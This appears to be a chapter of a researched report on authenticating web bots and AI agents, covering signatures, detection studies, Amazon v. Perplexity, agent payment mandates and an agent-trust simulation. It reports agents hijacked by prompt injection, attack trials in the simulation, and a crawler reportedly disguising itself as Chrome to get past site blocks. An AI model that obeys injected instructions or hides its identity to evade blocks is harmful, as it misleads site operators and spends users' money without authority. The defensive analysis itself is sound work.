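The IETF has not settled whether this would be a good thing. To clarify the argument, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists what websites and bots might want from authentication and how controversial each use is. Nottingham takes no side. The April 2026 version expired in October.

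Websites mostly agree that they need protection from bots that flood them with requests. They usually block the bot's network address, which also shuts out anyone else who uses it and gives blocked visitors no explanation. Nottingham notes that protecting against floods requires knowing only how a bot behaves, not who runs it. The dispute is over whether websites should also decide which bots may visit at all.

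Critics fear that once a standard for signing exists, websites will demand it from every bot. That would make new bots harder to introduce, and in some markets a few established companies could end up with most of the traffic. Others object that finer control over bots gives websites power over how people use them, including whether they can use accessibility software or an agent of their choice. Some also value bots as a check on powerful websites.

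Nottingham counts price checkers among the bots that stay anonymous on purpose, and mentions that some websites don't want bots to see their prices. If a price checker signs its requests, a hotel can recognise it and show it different rates from those it shows guests. The price checker would therefore have a legitimate reason not to sign even if signing were free and every other bot did it.

Supporters of site control answer that site owners pay for the traffic and have a right to decide what they serve to whom. AI has increased the load on their sites, and some bots belong to companies far more powerful than they are. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* argues that signatures let publishers choose which visitors to allow without guessing who they are. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this, since it offers site owners tools to screen bots and charge them for access.

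Small operators can also benefit from signing. A bot on rented servers loses its reputation when it moves to a new network address, and it may be penalised for what the address's previous user did. A signature lets it keep its own record when it moves. Voluntary signing therefore removes a barrier for newcomers, but a general requirement to sign would create a new one. Keys are easy to generate, but a newcomer would have difficulty getting websites, or the few companies that filter traffic for them, to recognise its key.

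Cloudflare's publications offer support both for and against suspecting unsigned bots. *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* proposes that AI bots should identify themselves truthfully, and eventually cryptographically. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* says that "if you have nothing to hide, declaring who you are should reduce friction". This promises a benefit to bots that sign and doesn't mention the others. But if signed bots meet less friction than before, unsigned ones meet more by comparison, and a reader could easily take the remark to mean that unsigned bots have something to hide. Meunier, also of Cloudflare, writes in the IETF draft that they might have nothing to hide.

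In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) goes further and recommends "No signature, no entry" for agents. He accepts that some agents work inside the customer's own browser and may be impossible to tell from the customer, so the rule would only affect agents that identify themselves as agents. An honest developer without a recognised key could get in by presenting its agent as Chrome. The rule would therefore encourage developers to hide their agents, and website operators would know less about their visitors than before.

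Loosemore's other advice is sounder because it applies to every visitor. He wants services to cap spending, ask the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. The hotel's text message is one such check, so the hotel has less need to decide what a missing signature means.

### Cloudflare starts to check conduct

Cloudflare's list of verified bots originally covered services that one company runs for its own purposes, such as search engines. In July 2025, Cloudflare began letting these bots prove their identity with message signatures. It later added a signed-agent category for automation that individual users direct. Until recently, websites on Cloudflare let in all verified bots automatically. Access now depends on the bot's category, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

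On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) described a system that keeps monitoring bots after they are approved. It measures whether a bot obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website states which pages bots may visit, and whether the bot slows down when a website replies that it is receiving too many requests. Cloudflare plans to publish a "trust band" for each bot based on these observations. Customers will later be able to set the lowest band they accept, though Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, notes that the company has set no date.

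In Rijo's account, Cloudflare distinguishes the risk of a single request, which can change quickly, from trust, which comes from consistent behaviour over time. A missing signature could count towards a request's risk, as in the formula, but it can't add to anyone's record because the website has no name to attach it to. Trust bands give bots roughly what forwarded email lacked, a shared record of how known senders behave.

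Cloudflare measures only some of the behaviour that makes an agent trustworthy. An agent can respect every robots.txt file and still follow a prompt injection that makes it spend the traveller's money. Good bands could also lead websites to check signed traffic less carefully, which would make a hijacked agent from a well-regarded operator more valuable to an attacker.

Scoring named bots may also change who stays unsigned. An operator with a good record gains from signing, while one whose rating is falling may do better by not signing. In a similar case, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its verified list in 2025, saying the company had tried to fetch pages from websites that had opted out and then tried to get around their blocks. Rijo reports that the later requests carried the label of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. If other poorly rated bots do the same,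 the unsigned group will contain more bad actors, but they will be mixed in with human visitors.

### The person behind a signed agent

A signature alone doesn't identify the user behind a personal agent. If Muse signs a booking, the hotel knows the request comes from Meta's service but not which of its users sent it, so the traveller and a fraudster look the same. Before agents, the hotel could often tell them apart by their devices, locations or past visits.

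Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, addresses this gap for agents, such as Muse and OpenAI's dots, that run on a company's computers and act for individual people. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarises its main demand, which is that users and websites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent stands between them. A website should be able to recognise a returning customer, and hold an abusive one to account, as if that person had visited directly.

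Cloudflare's customers can already use one tool of this kind, a Hashed User ID that distinguishes the accounts behind a shared agent. With it, the hotel can block a single abusive user without turning away everyone else who uses Muse. As a longer-term solution, Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take proposals to standards bodies including the IETF. Cloudflare has not named the members. The coalition largely covers what the working group's charter excludes, so a complete standard for the Lisbon booking would have to combine both groups' work.

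If requests could also carry a user identifier, verifiers would have to decide what to infer when it is missing. A hotel might receive a request with Meta's signature but no identifier for the traveller. What the hotel should infer from that depends on how many honest personal agents supply one. At first hardly any will, so the hotel should infer no more from a missing identifier than from a missing signature today.

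Cloudflare also expects agents to overtake human browsing soon, though it gives no date or current figure. It argues that websites could then no longer just block intermediaries and ask people to visit in person. A missing signature could also become stronger evidence of harm. When people make 43% of requests, a missing signature can multiply the odds that a request is harmful by at most 2.3. If people made 5% and every honest agent signed, the limit would be about 20.

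That would require honest agents to run mainly on the servers of companies that sign their requests, and many don't. OpenClaw, for example, can run on a person's own machine, and other agents operate the person's existing browser. Cloudflare treats these local agents separately. As local agents spread, people could browse less themselves without the number of harmless unsigned requests falling.

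## Agents that do not declare themselves: detection studies and Amazon v. Perplexity

People's browsers don't sign requests, and many agents use an ordinary browser without identifying themselves. So before the Lisbon hotel can ask why an agent didn't sign, it has to judge whether the visitor is an agent. In 2026, three research groups published tests of agent detection, and American courts considered Amazon's complaint that Perplexity had let its agent shop on Amazon without identifying it.

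### How well websites can recognise undeclared agents

All three groups built test websites, sent known agents and people to them, and recorded what the sites could observe. Each group then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify who had made each visit.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students with seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Agents and students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The researchers ran each agent 1,000 times and recorded 546 student sessions. They used F1 to measure how well a classifier identified agents. F1 equals 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes and falls with both missed and wrong identifications. The classifier scored 0.82 using only browser and device characteristics, 0.999 using typing, scrolling and mouse movement, and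 1.0 using everything together.

The classifier scored lower on unfamiliar tasks. Trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 from behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser data added. It can only choose one of the seven agents or a person, so it would misidentify an eighth agent, possibly as a person.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Its classifier combined request timing, network connection details and behaviour on the page. It identified every agent and person correctly from complete sessions, but its F1 score was only somewhat above 0.6 after three requests. A hotel that wants to stop a visitor early would have to rely on the less accurate result.

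The participants used a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the technical data recorded for people may partly reflect that laptop. Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal where a visit came from, and the combined score stayed perfect because behaviour alone separated the groups. They did not test new versions of the agents or agents altered to resemble people, and they expect accuracy to decline as agents change.

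In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that used only technical data, which a site can collect in a single visit, and left out behaviour. It reached 99.3% accuracy across six agents, conventional automation tools and human visits. The human visits were the researchers' own, from two Linux computers. Without browser data, accuracy was 81%, mainly because agents running on a user's own machine share its network address and connection characteristics.

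This group did test one kind of altered agent, those running in the "stealth" modes that some developers offer to make their agents less conspicuous. These modes often made the agents easier to detect. But the classifier had been trained on examples of them, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a mode it hadn't seen.

Commercial defences did worse than these classifiers. Wang and colleagues enabled Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and only one of the seven agents, Manus, failed to complete its tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the researchers suspect that Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself.

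### How false alarms change the meaning of "unsigned agent"

A hotel would need to know how often a detector mistakes a person for an agent. None of the three studies gives a false-positive rate for the general public, but the *FP-Agent* result suggests a range. Its best classifier made no mistakes on a held-out fifth of the sessions, about 109 of which came from students. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of people would still make no mistakes on 109 human sessions about one time in 20. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly 2.7%. It could also be higher, since each student contributed several sessions and students are not typical of hotel guests.

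Suppose the hotel receives 100,000 visits, 95,000 from people and 5,000 from agents. All the people are harmless, but 1% of the agents (50) are harmful, and those 50 never sign. The detector recognises every agent but also flags some people as agents.

| Honest agents that sign | False-positive rate | People flagged as agents | Honest agents without a signature | Harmful agents | Share of flagged, unsigned visits that are harmful |
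|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0 | 495 | 50 | 9.2% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 2,565 | 495 | 50 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 95 | 50 | 50 | 26% |
| 99% | 2.7% | 2,565 | 50 | 50 | 1.9% |

With a perfect detector, raising coverage from 90% to 99% increases the harmful share of unsigned agents from 9% to 50%. With a false-positive rate of 2.7%, the share rises only from 1.6% to 1.9%, because nearly all the visitors flagged as unsigned agents are people. Even if every honest agent signed, only about 66% of the harmless visitors flagged as agents would have a signature, so the likelihood ratio for a missing signature could not exceed about 2.9.

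The detector may also miss agents. If it missed half of the harmful ones, the share in the last row would fall to about 0.9%.

With the costs assumed earlier for a hotel booking, sending a text message would still be worthwhile at 1.9%, but refusal would turn away mostly human guests. Refusing unsigned agents makes sense only with a much better detector. Showing with the same confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 human sessions with no false positives.

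Those sessions would also have to come from people who use computers in different ways. Someone who dictates text, uses a screen reader or navigates by keyboard probably leaves different traces from a student using a mouse. None of the three studies reports results for such users, and detectors could mistake them for agents more often than other people.

### What an agent loses by declaring itself

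The hotel would need no detector if agents declared themselves. The simplest way for an agent's software to do this is to put its name in the User-Agent string, without a signature. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how doing so changes the pages that websites return. In October 2026 they requested pages from popular websites with the same software and network connection, changing only the name. They also fetched each page repeatedly under Chrome's name to measure how much it changed on its own. They got usable comparisons for 4,705 sites.

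| Name given to the website | Sites that refused it but accepted Chrome | Sites that served it a different page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (collects training data for OpenAI) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Travel and retail sites, which booking and shopping agents need most, were among those that tended to refuse requests made under any automated client's name. Less popular sites refused less often, with 8–11% rejecting requests that carried the names of agents that fetch pages for users.

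An agent's operator often can't find out about these refusals in advance, because 88% of the sites that refused such agents had not excluded them in robots.txt. Intermediaries often enforce the refusals. Cloudflare and Akamai, another company that delivers and protects websites, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals.

Altered pages were rarer, and sites often served a different page to the unknown bot too. One major news publisher, however, served AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text. It did not show that text to ordinary browsers or to software using the name of Google's search crawler. A user who reads only the agent's summary couldn't know the text was an advertisement aimed at the agent.

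Refusals also affect what agents tell their users. Chen and colleagues had six AI models summarise pages and answer questions about them. When a model was given a refusal notice instead of the page, its answer was almost always materially different.

Many of the sites that refused the researchers' software may have been protecting themselves against an impostor, because it was only imitating ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers therefore tried to retrieve 180 of the refused pages with Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which works from network addresses that Anthropic publishes. It retrieved 77% of them. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%.

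Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot 0.9% of the time and the bot that called itself ChatGPT-User without proof 27% of the time. The penalty therefore falls mainly on agents that give a well-known name without proof. An unproven name can do more harm than silence, whereas Grossman expected buyers to treat unbacked claims the same as silence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that signed requests would help, since they let operators prove who they are without owning a range of network addresses. This is plausible, but their experiment tested addresses rather than signatures. Sites also recognise the name of Anthropic's fetcher, and a start-up would lack that recognition even with a valid signature.

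For now, honest developers who can't prove an agent's identity have a practical reason to leave out its name, so a missing name is weak evidence of fraud.

### Privacy and assistive tools

Users may also prefer that their agents don't declare themselves. A declaration reveals to every site that the visitor is using an agent, and often which company supplies it. If a person uses an agent because they can't see the screen or control a mouse, the declaration may hint at a disability they would rather not disclose when booking a hotel. They may also fear losing access, because a site that blocks shopping agents may not make an exception for people who need one.

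Detection also reduces visitors' privacy. To recognise agents by their behaviour, the hotel has to record how all its visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, and such data can single out individual people. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which a person lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. To find a few undeclared agents, the hotel would collect identifying data about many guests who have nothing to do with them.

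### The dispute over Comet

Comet is a web browser that runs on the customer's computer. The customer can ask its optional AI assistant to find or buy something on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's browser carries out those instructions. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, stresses that Amazon receives requests only from the customer's browser, never directly from Perplexity's servers.

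According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked.

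Perplexity answered that the assistant acts for a customer who is entitled to shop on Amazon. On appeal, Perplexity argued that Comet does the same thing as a person visiting the store with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet does far more than display pages and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

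The main legal question was whether Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon relied on a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this decision, a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues to access the platform after receiving a letter telling it to stop, that access is unauthorised.

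The courts ruled as follows:

- **March 2026:** A federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.
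- **17 March 2026:** The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the injunction on the day it was due to take effect.
- **4 August 2026:** Three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.
- **10 September 2026:** After Amazon had asked for a rehearing before the full Ninth Circuit, the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

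The September decision keeps the injunction out of force while the case continues in the district court. No court has yet finally ruled on Amazon's claims.

The August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer was the one gaining access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

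The Ninth Circuit kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Ropes & Gray point out that the result might be different for an agent whose company contacts a website from its own servers. ChatGPT Agent works this way and signs its requests, so a company whose agent identifies itself could face more legal risk than one whose undeclared agent runs on a customer's computer.

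### Breaking a rule and meaning harm

Amazon complained both that Perplexity had disregarded its wishes and that it had done so covertly. These complaints need different evidence. To establish that an undeclared agent broke a rule, Amazon has to show that the rule applied and that an agent visited without identifying itself. It doesn't need to know how many other agents identify themselves, or whether the customer or Perplexity meant any harm. A customer who has Comet reorder printer paper might breach Amazon's terms even if they pay for everything they buy.

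To infer a shopper's intent from a missing agent label, Amazon would need a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the label is to be missing when the shopper is honest and when the shopper has stolen someone's account. If Comet never identifies its assistant, the label is missing in both cases, so Amazon can't learn anything about the shopper from its absence.

Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant provides some information about the company. Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted to identify the assistant, so ignorance can't explain the refusal. But it also knew that Amazon would use the label to block the assistant. An honest company that believed its customers were entitled to use the assistant would have had that reason to refuse, and so would a company with something worse to hide.

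According to Law360, the injunction barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. If it had taken effect, Perplexity could have violated it even if Comet had signed every request. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction first, so Comet's continued use on Amazon after March did not violate it.

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision doesn't prevent Amazon from using its terms of service to regulate its customers' access. Ropes & Gray note that operators may also have claims for breach of contract or unfair competition. They cite hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data was not hacking, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

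Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the Amazon ruling alongside McCarthy, sees risks in relying on such terms, because people could face serious legal consequences for everyday browsing if they had to check each site's permission first. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes when the company had stated them clearly.

In 2026, Amazon introduced a separate rule that requires AI agents used by sellers on its marketplace to identify themselves. Amazon has a continuing business relationship with these sellers, so it can tell them about the rule and give them time to comply. An undeclared agent covered by the rule is then in breach even if most other agents are undeclared too.

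The rule could also make a missing declaration better evidence of bad intent. If 95% of honest sellers' agents complied and half of dishonest sellers' agents did, a missing declaration would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 10. Amazon would first have to recognise that an agent, rather than an employee, was using the seller's account. It could compare the activity with the account's history, which the Lisbon hotel can't do for a first-time guest.

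Sellers are more likely to comply if Amazon lets declared agents keep working. Amazon would have blocked Comet if it had carried the label Amazon wanted, so Perplexity had little to gain from providing it. If the hotel wants agents to declare themselves, it should promise to accept their bookings, subject to the same checks it applies to any other guest's.

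## Agent payments and tool calls: systems where a signature is required

Amazon asks its sellers' agents to identify themselves, but some payment schemes and company networks require agents to sign what they do. In such a closed system, an unsigned action is either a breach of the rules or a fault, even if hardly any agents elsewhere sign anything. The operator can refuse the action without estimating legitimate or harmful coverage (g or b), but still needs estimates of that kind to judge whether the sender was an attacker, because honest faults can easily outnumber attacks.

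### One booking under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. An agent has to present a mandate, which is signed proof of what its user allowed.

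Suppose the traveller wants the agent to book the Lisbon room overnight, without asking again. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable rooms and hotels, and the other limits the payment to €300. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The traveller reads the mandates on a screen controlled by ordinary code, not by a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both with the traveller's key.
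3. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout that states what it is selling and at what price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for this booking and one for this payment. Both contain a hash of the hotel's checkout, so neither is valid for a different booking.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the traveller's card details. This company checks them and returns a payment token.
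6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the hotel, which compares them with its own checkout and with the traveller's limits. The hotel's payment processor checks the payment mandates before it takes the money.
7. The hotel and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the traveller is available, they can approve the final booking themselves, and the agent doesn't have to sign anything.

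The "traveller's key" in the second step may not belong to the traveller. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the traveller a digital credential, and the traveller's wallet signs with it. The hotel only has to trust the issuer, so the traveller can use the same credential with many agents, including one from an unknown developer. In the other, the company behind the agent signs on the traveller's behalf, and the hotel has to decide whether to trust each company. A new company faces the newcomer's problem again, even if it signs everything correctly. The hotel also has no evidence that the traveller agreed beyond that company's claim.

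Mandates limit what a hijacked agent can do. An attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent choose the worst room on the traveller's list, but it couldn't spend €400 or pay a hotel the traveller hadn't approved. It might try to spend the €300 twice. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent may ignore this rule. Payment companies may refuse the second mandate, though AP2 doesn't oblige them to.

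### A purchase without a mandate

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a merchant must receive a suitable checkout mandate before it completes an agent's purchase. AP2 leaves the rest of the shopping process to other protocols, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). With UCP, the merchant and the agent's platform each publish a list of supported features. If both lists include AP2, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* locks the session, so neither side may return to an ordinary checkout and the merchant must reject a purchase that arrives without a mandate.

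Most of the purchases the hotel rejects may come from honest agents. Suppose the hotel handles 100,000 locked sessions, in which software faults lose 100 mandates and ten attackers try to pay without one. Faults account for about 91% of the missing mandates. Rejecting all 110 purchases is still sensible, because an honest agent can fix the problem and try again, while accepting them would let attackers easily avoid the mandate. But the hotel shouldn't report the 110 senders as fraudsters or ban their platforms.

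The lock takes effect only after both sides have agreed to use AP2. A fraudster can shop through a platform that doesn't list AP2, and the hotel will offer an ordinary checkout if it still has one. Similarly, on a first visit to a website that uses HSTS, the browser has not yet received the instruction to insist on encryption. AP2 also allows a purchase to fall back to a process without agents if the merchant doesn't support mandates or can't check one of the user's conditions. The hotel can prevent this only by requiring mandates from every agent, and it would then have to recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

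An agent can also type a card number into the hotel's normal payment form. The purchase then looks like the traveller's own, so the hotel and the bank can't conclude anything from a missing mandate. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, may develop a common indicator for payments that involve agents, along with checks on the agents themselves.

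### How Visa and Mastercard differ, and how far they have got

AP2 mainly proves what the user authorised and leaves the choice of trustworthy agents to the shopping protocol. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts by verifying the agent. An approved agent signs its web request with HTTP message signatures, which Web Bot Auth also uses, and the merchant checks the signature. Further signatures help the merchant recognise the customer and take the payment. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can distinguish approved agents from malicious bots, but sets no rule for a request without a signature, so merchants have to choose their own response.

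Mastercard suggests a stricter response in its Agent Pay framework, which lets the company that delivers a retailer's web pages check agents with Web Bot Auth, admit those Mastercard has approved and block "untrusted traffic". But a retailer can't treat every unsigned visitor as untrusted, because its human customers don't sign. An approved agent enters a one-time code into the ordinary card fields, so the retailer needs no new checkout. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent specification, like AP2's mandates, records what the customer authorised.

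Adoption of agent payments is at an early stage. In September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). The following month, PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number within months. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) described agent transactions as limited and purchases between businesses as more promising.

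Few merchants seem ready. A Visa executive told reporters in July that "a couple of marquee merchants" in Europe had fully integrated the Trusted Agent Protocol, according to Payment Expert (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) described merchants and payment processors as still preparing for agents' purchases. Consumers are hesitant too. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

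Counts of partners and merchants don't show what share of agents' payments carry a credential. A bank should therefore treat a payment without one like any other card payment, unless it knows the purchase began in a scheme that requires mandates.

### One tool call, and what the protocols leave out

Agents also call other software for tasks besides payment. Suppose the Lisbon hotel runs its own agent for guests' requests, and the traveller asks to arrive a day later. The agent calls a tool on the hotel's booking server, giving the tool's name, the reservation number and the new date. The call might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models with tools and data.

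The MCP specification of November 2025 makes authorisation optional. A server reached over the web can demand an access token, which the agent's software attaches to each request, and the specification recommends a standard way to issue these tokens. A program that runs on the same machine as its tools gets its credentials from its environment. If an agent changes the date of a hotel reservation, neither method involves a signature over the tool's name and the new date. The booking server can tell that the caller held a valid token, but a program that had stolen the token could have made the same call. The hotel also could not later prove to an outsider which agent changed the reservation.

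Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find and call one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing its skills and how to reach it. In version 0.3 of the specification, from July 2025, a server must authenticate incoming requests using the method declared in its card. Signing the card is optional, and the specification defines no signature for individual messages.

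An unsigned card or tool call is therefore normal under both protocols. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) adds that neither MCP nor the common tools for building agents give an agent an identity that another organisation can verify. Nguyen and Husain see little harm in this within a single deployment, where every agent is trusted by default. A company that wants to treat a missing signature as evidence of a problem has to require signatures itself and give every agent a way to sign.

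### How SPIFFE ties a key to a running program

Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) warns that a malicious program could publish an Agent Card listing itself as the payment processor. Inside the hotel's network, such a program could sign the Agent Card with its own key and wait for other agents to send it payment card details.

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, deals with this by naming a program according to where and how it runs. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues the matching keys and certificates. Red Hat, a software company, uses both in Kagenti, a tool for managing agents on Kubernetes, which is a system that runs programs across many computers. The process works like this for the hotel's booking agent:

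1. The hotel's administrators decide which Kubernetes account may run the booking agent.
2. When the agent starts, SPIRE checks which account it is really running under. It then issues a certificate that contains the name of that account.
3. A helper program uses the matching private key to sign the Agent Card and attaches the certificate.
4. Kagenti checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the account in the certificate with the one that the administrators approved.

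The malicious program can copy the booking agent's card, but it runs under a different account, so SPIRE won't issue it a certificate with the right name. If the program changes the address in a signed card, the signature check fails.

Administrators can choose what happens after a failed check. In audit mode, Kagenti logs a warning and continues to trust the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can block most of the agent's network traffic. Starting in audit mode gives a company time to find legitimate agents it forgot to register, much as Windows records uncertified drivers for a while before it blocks them.

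These checks don't cover how the card was made, so if someone alters it in the system that builds the agent, the genuine program will sign the altered version. To prevent this, Red Hat is considering signatures from the build system, using Sigstore, the service behind npm's provenance records.

A signature on the card doesn't cover the agent's calls either. Red Hat plans to use encrypted connections for those calls, with both programs presenting their certificates. If a call came directly from the agent, the booking server could then identify which program made it and refuse calls from programs that weren't on its list.

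### The Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation

Nguyen and Husain tested how much a required identity helps when agents work across organisations. They simulated eight organisations with departments like a university's, each with five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. Each organisation had its own certificate authority, with no central authority over them.

The researchers defined 14 attacks and ran them on two of the organisations. They tried most of the attacks with five wordings on five AI models, three times each, for 75 trials per attack. They added the defences one layer at a time:

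- **Identity:** the sender must sign its request with a private key.
- **Trust:** the sender must have a current certificate from a recognised organisation.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, tools and instructions must match the approved versions.
- **Policy:** the agent may not do certain things, such as write to another organisation's records.

A fifth layer kept a signed log. Five AI models judged each trial by majority vote. The table shows the share of trials in which they found that the attack had been stopped.

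| Attack | No defences | Identity only | All four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Another organisation orders an unauthorised change to records | 15% | 19% | 71% |
| Compromised agent asks for another office's data | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| Staff member tries to export financial records | 96% | 87% | 81% |
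| Hidden instructions in the data hijack the agent | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 21% | 32% |

Without defences, the outsider failed only when the model happened to refuse. Once the system required a signature, it rejected every request from the outsider before the request reached a model.

Identity helped much less against the other attacks, because the people or programs behind them had valid credentials or acted through an agent that did. Replacing the model, for example, didn't change the agent's key. Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 49% with identity alone and to 84% with all four layers. Some of those results are inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks tested in full, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

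The last four rows show no reliable improvement. Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise where no defence targets the attack, so the fall from 96% to 81% doesn't establish that the defences helped against the dishonest staff member. The researchers didn't try to block requests that combine data from two offices, since honest staff sometimes need to make them. The log flags them for review instead.

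A simulation can show whether a check works as designed and which attacks it leaves open. The 100% result for the outsider was built in, because the program refuses every request without a key. The 20% result and the rows that barely changed are more informative. The 20% shows how little the models' own caution helped. The models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones might refuse more often. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

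The experiment can't supply a likelihood ratio for a real network. The researchers chose the mix of attacks, so the share that came from someone without a key (one of 14) doesn't estimate how often real attackers lack one. Honest tasks succeeded about as often with all the defences as without them (92% and 91%), but every honest agent in the simulation had a working key. The simulation also ran as a single program, so signatures never crossed a network and it couldn't measure how often honest agents lose them in transit.

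### Innocent faults in a closed system

In real systems, a signature can stop being valid for ordinary reasons, such as expiry. An open mandate in AP2's documentation is valid for one hour, and the protocol recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. If the traveller's agent takes 70 minutes to find a room, the hotel has to reject an honest booking. Nguyen and Husain's system likewise refuses an agent whose certificate has expired, even if nothing else about the agent has changed.

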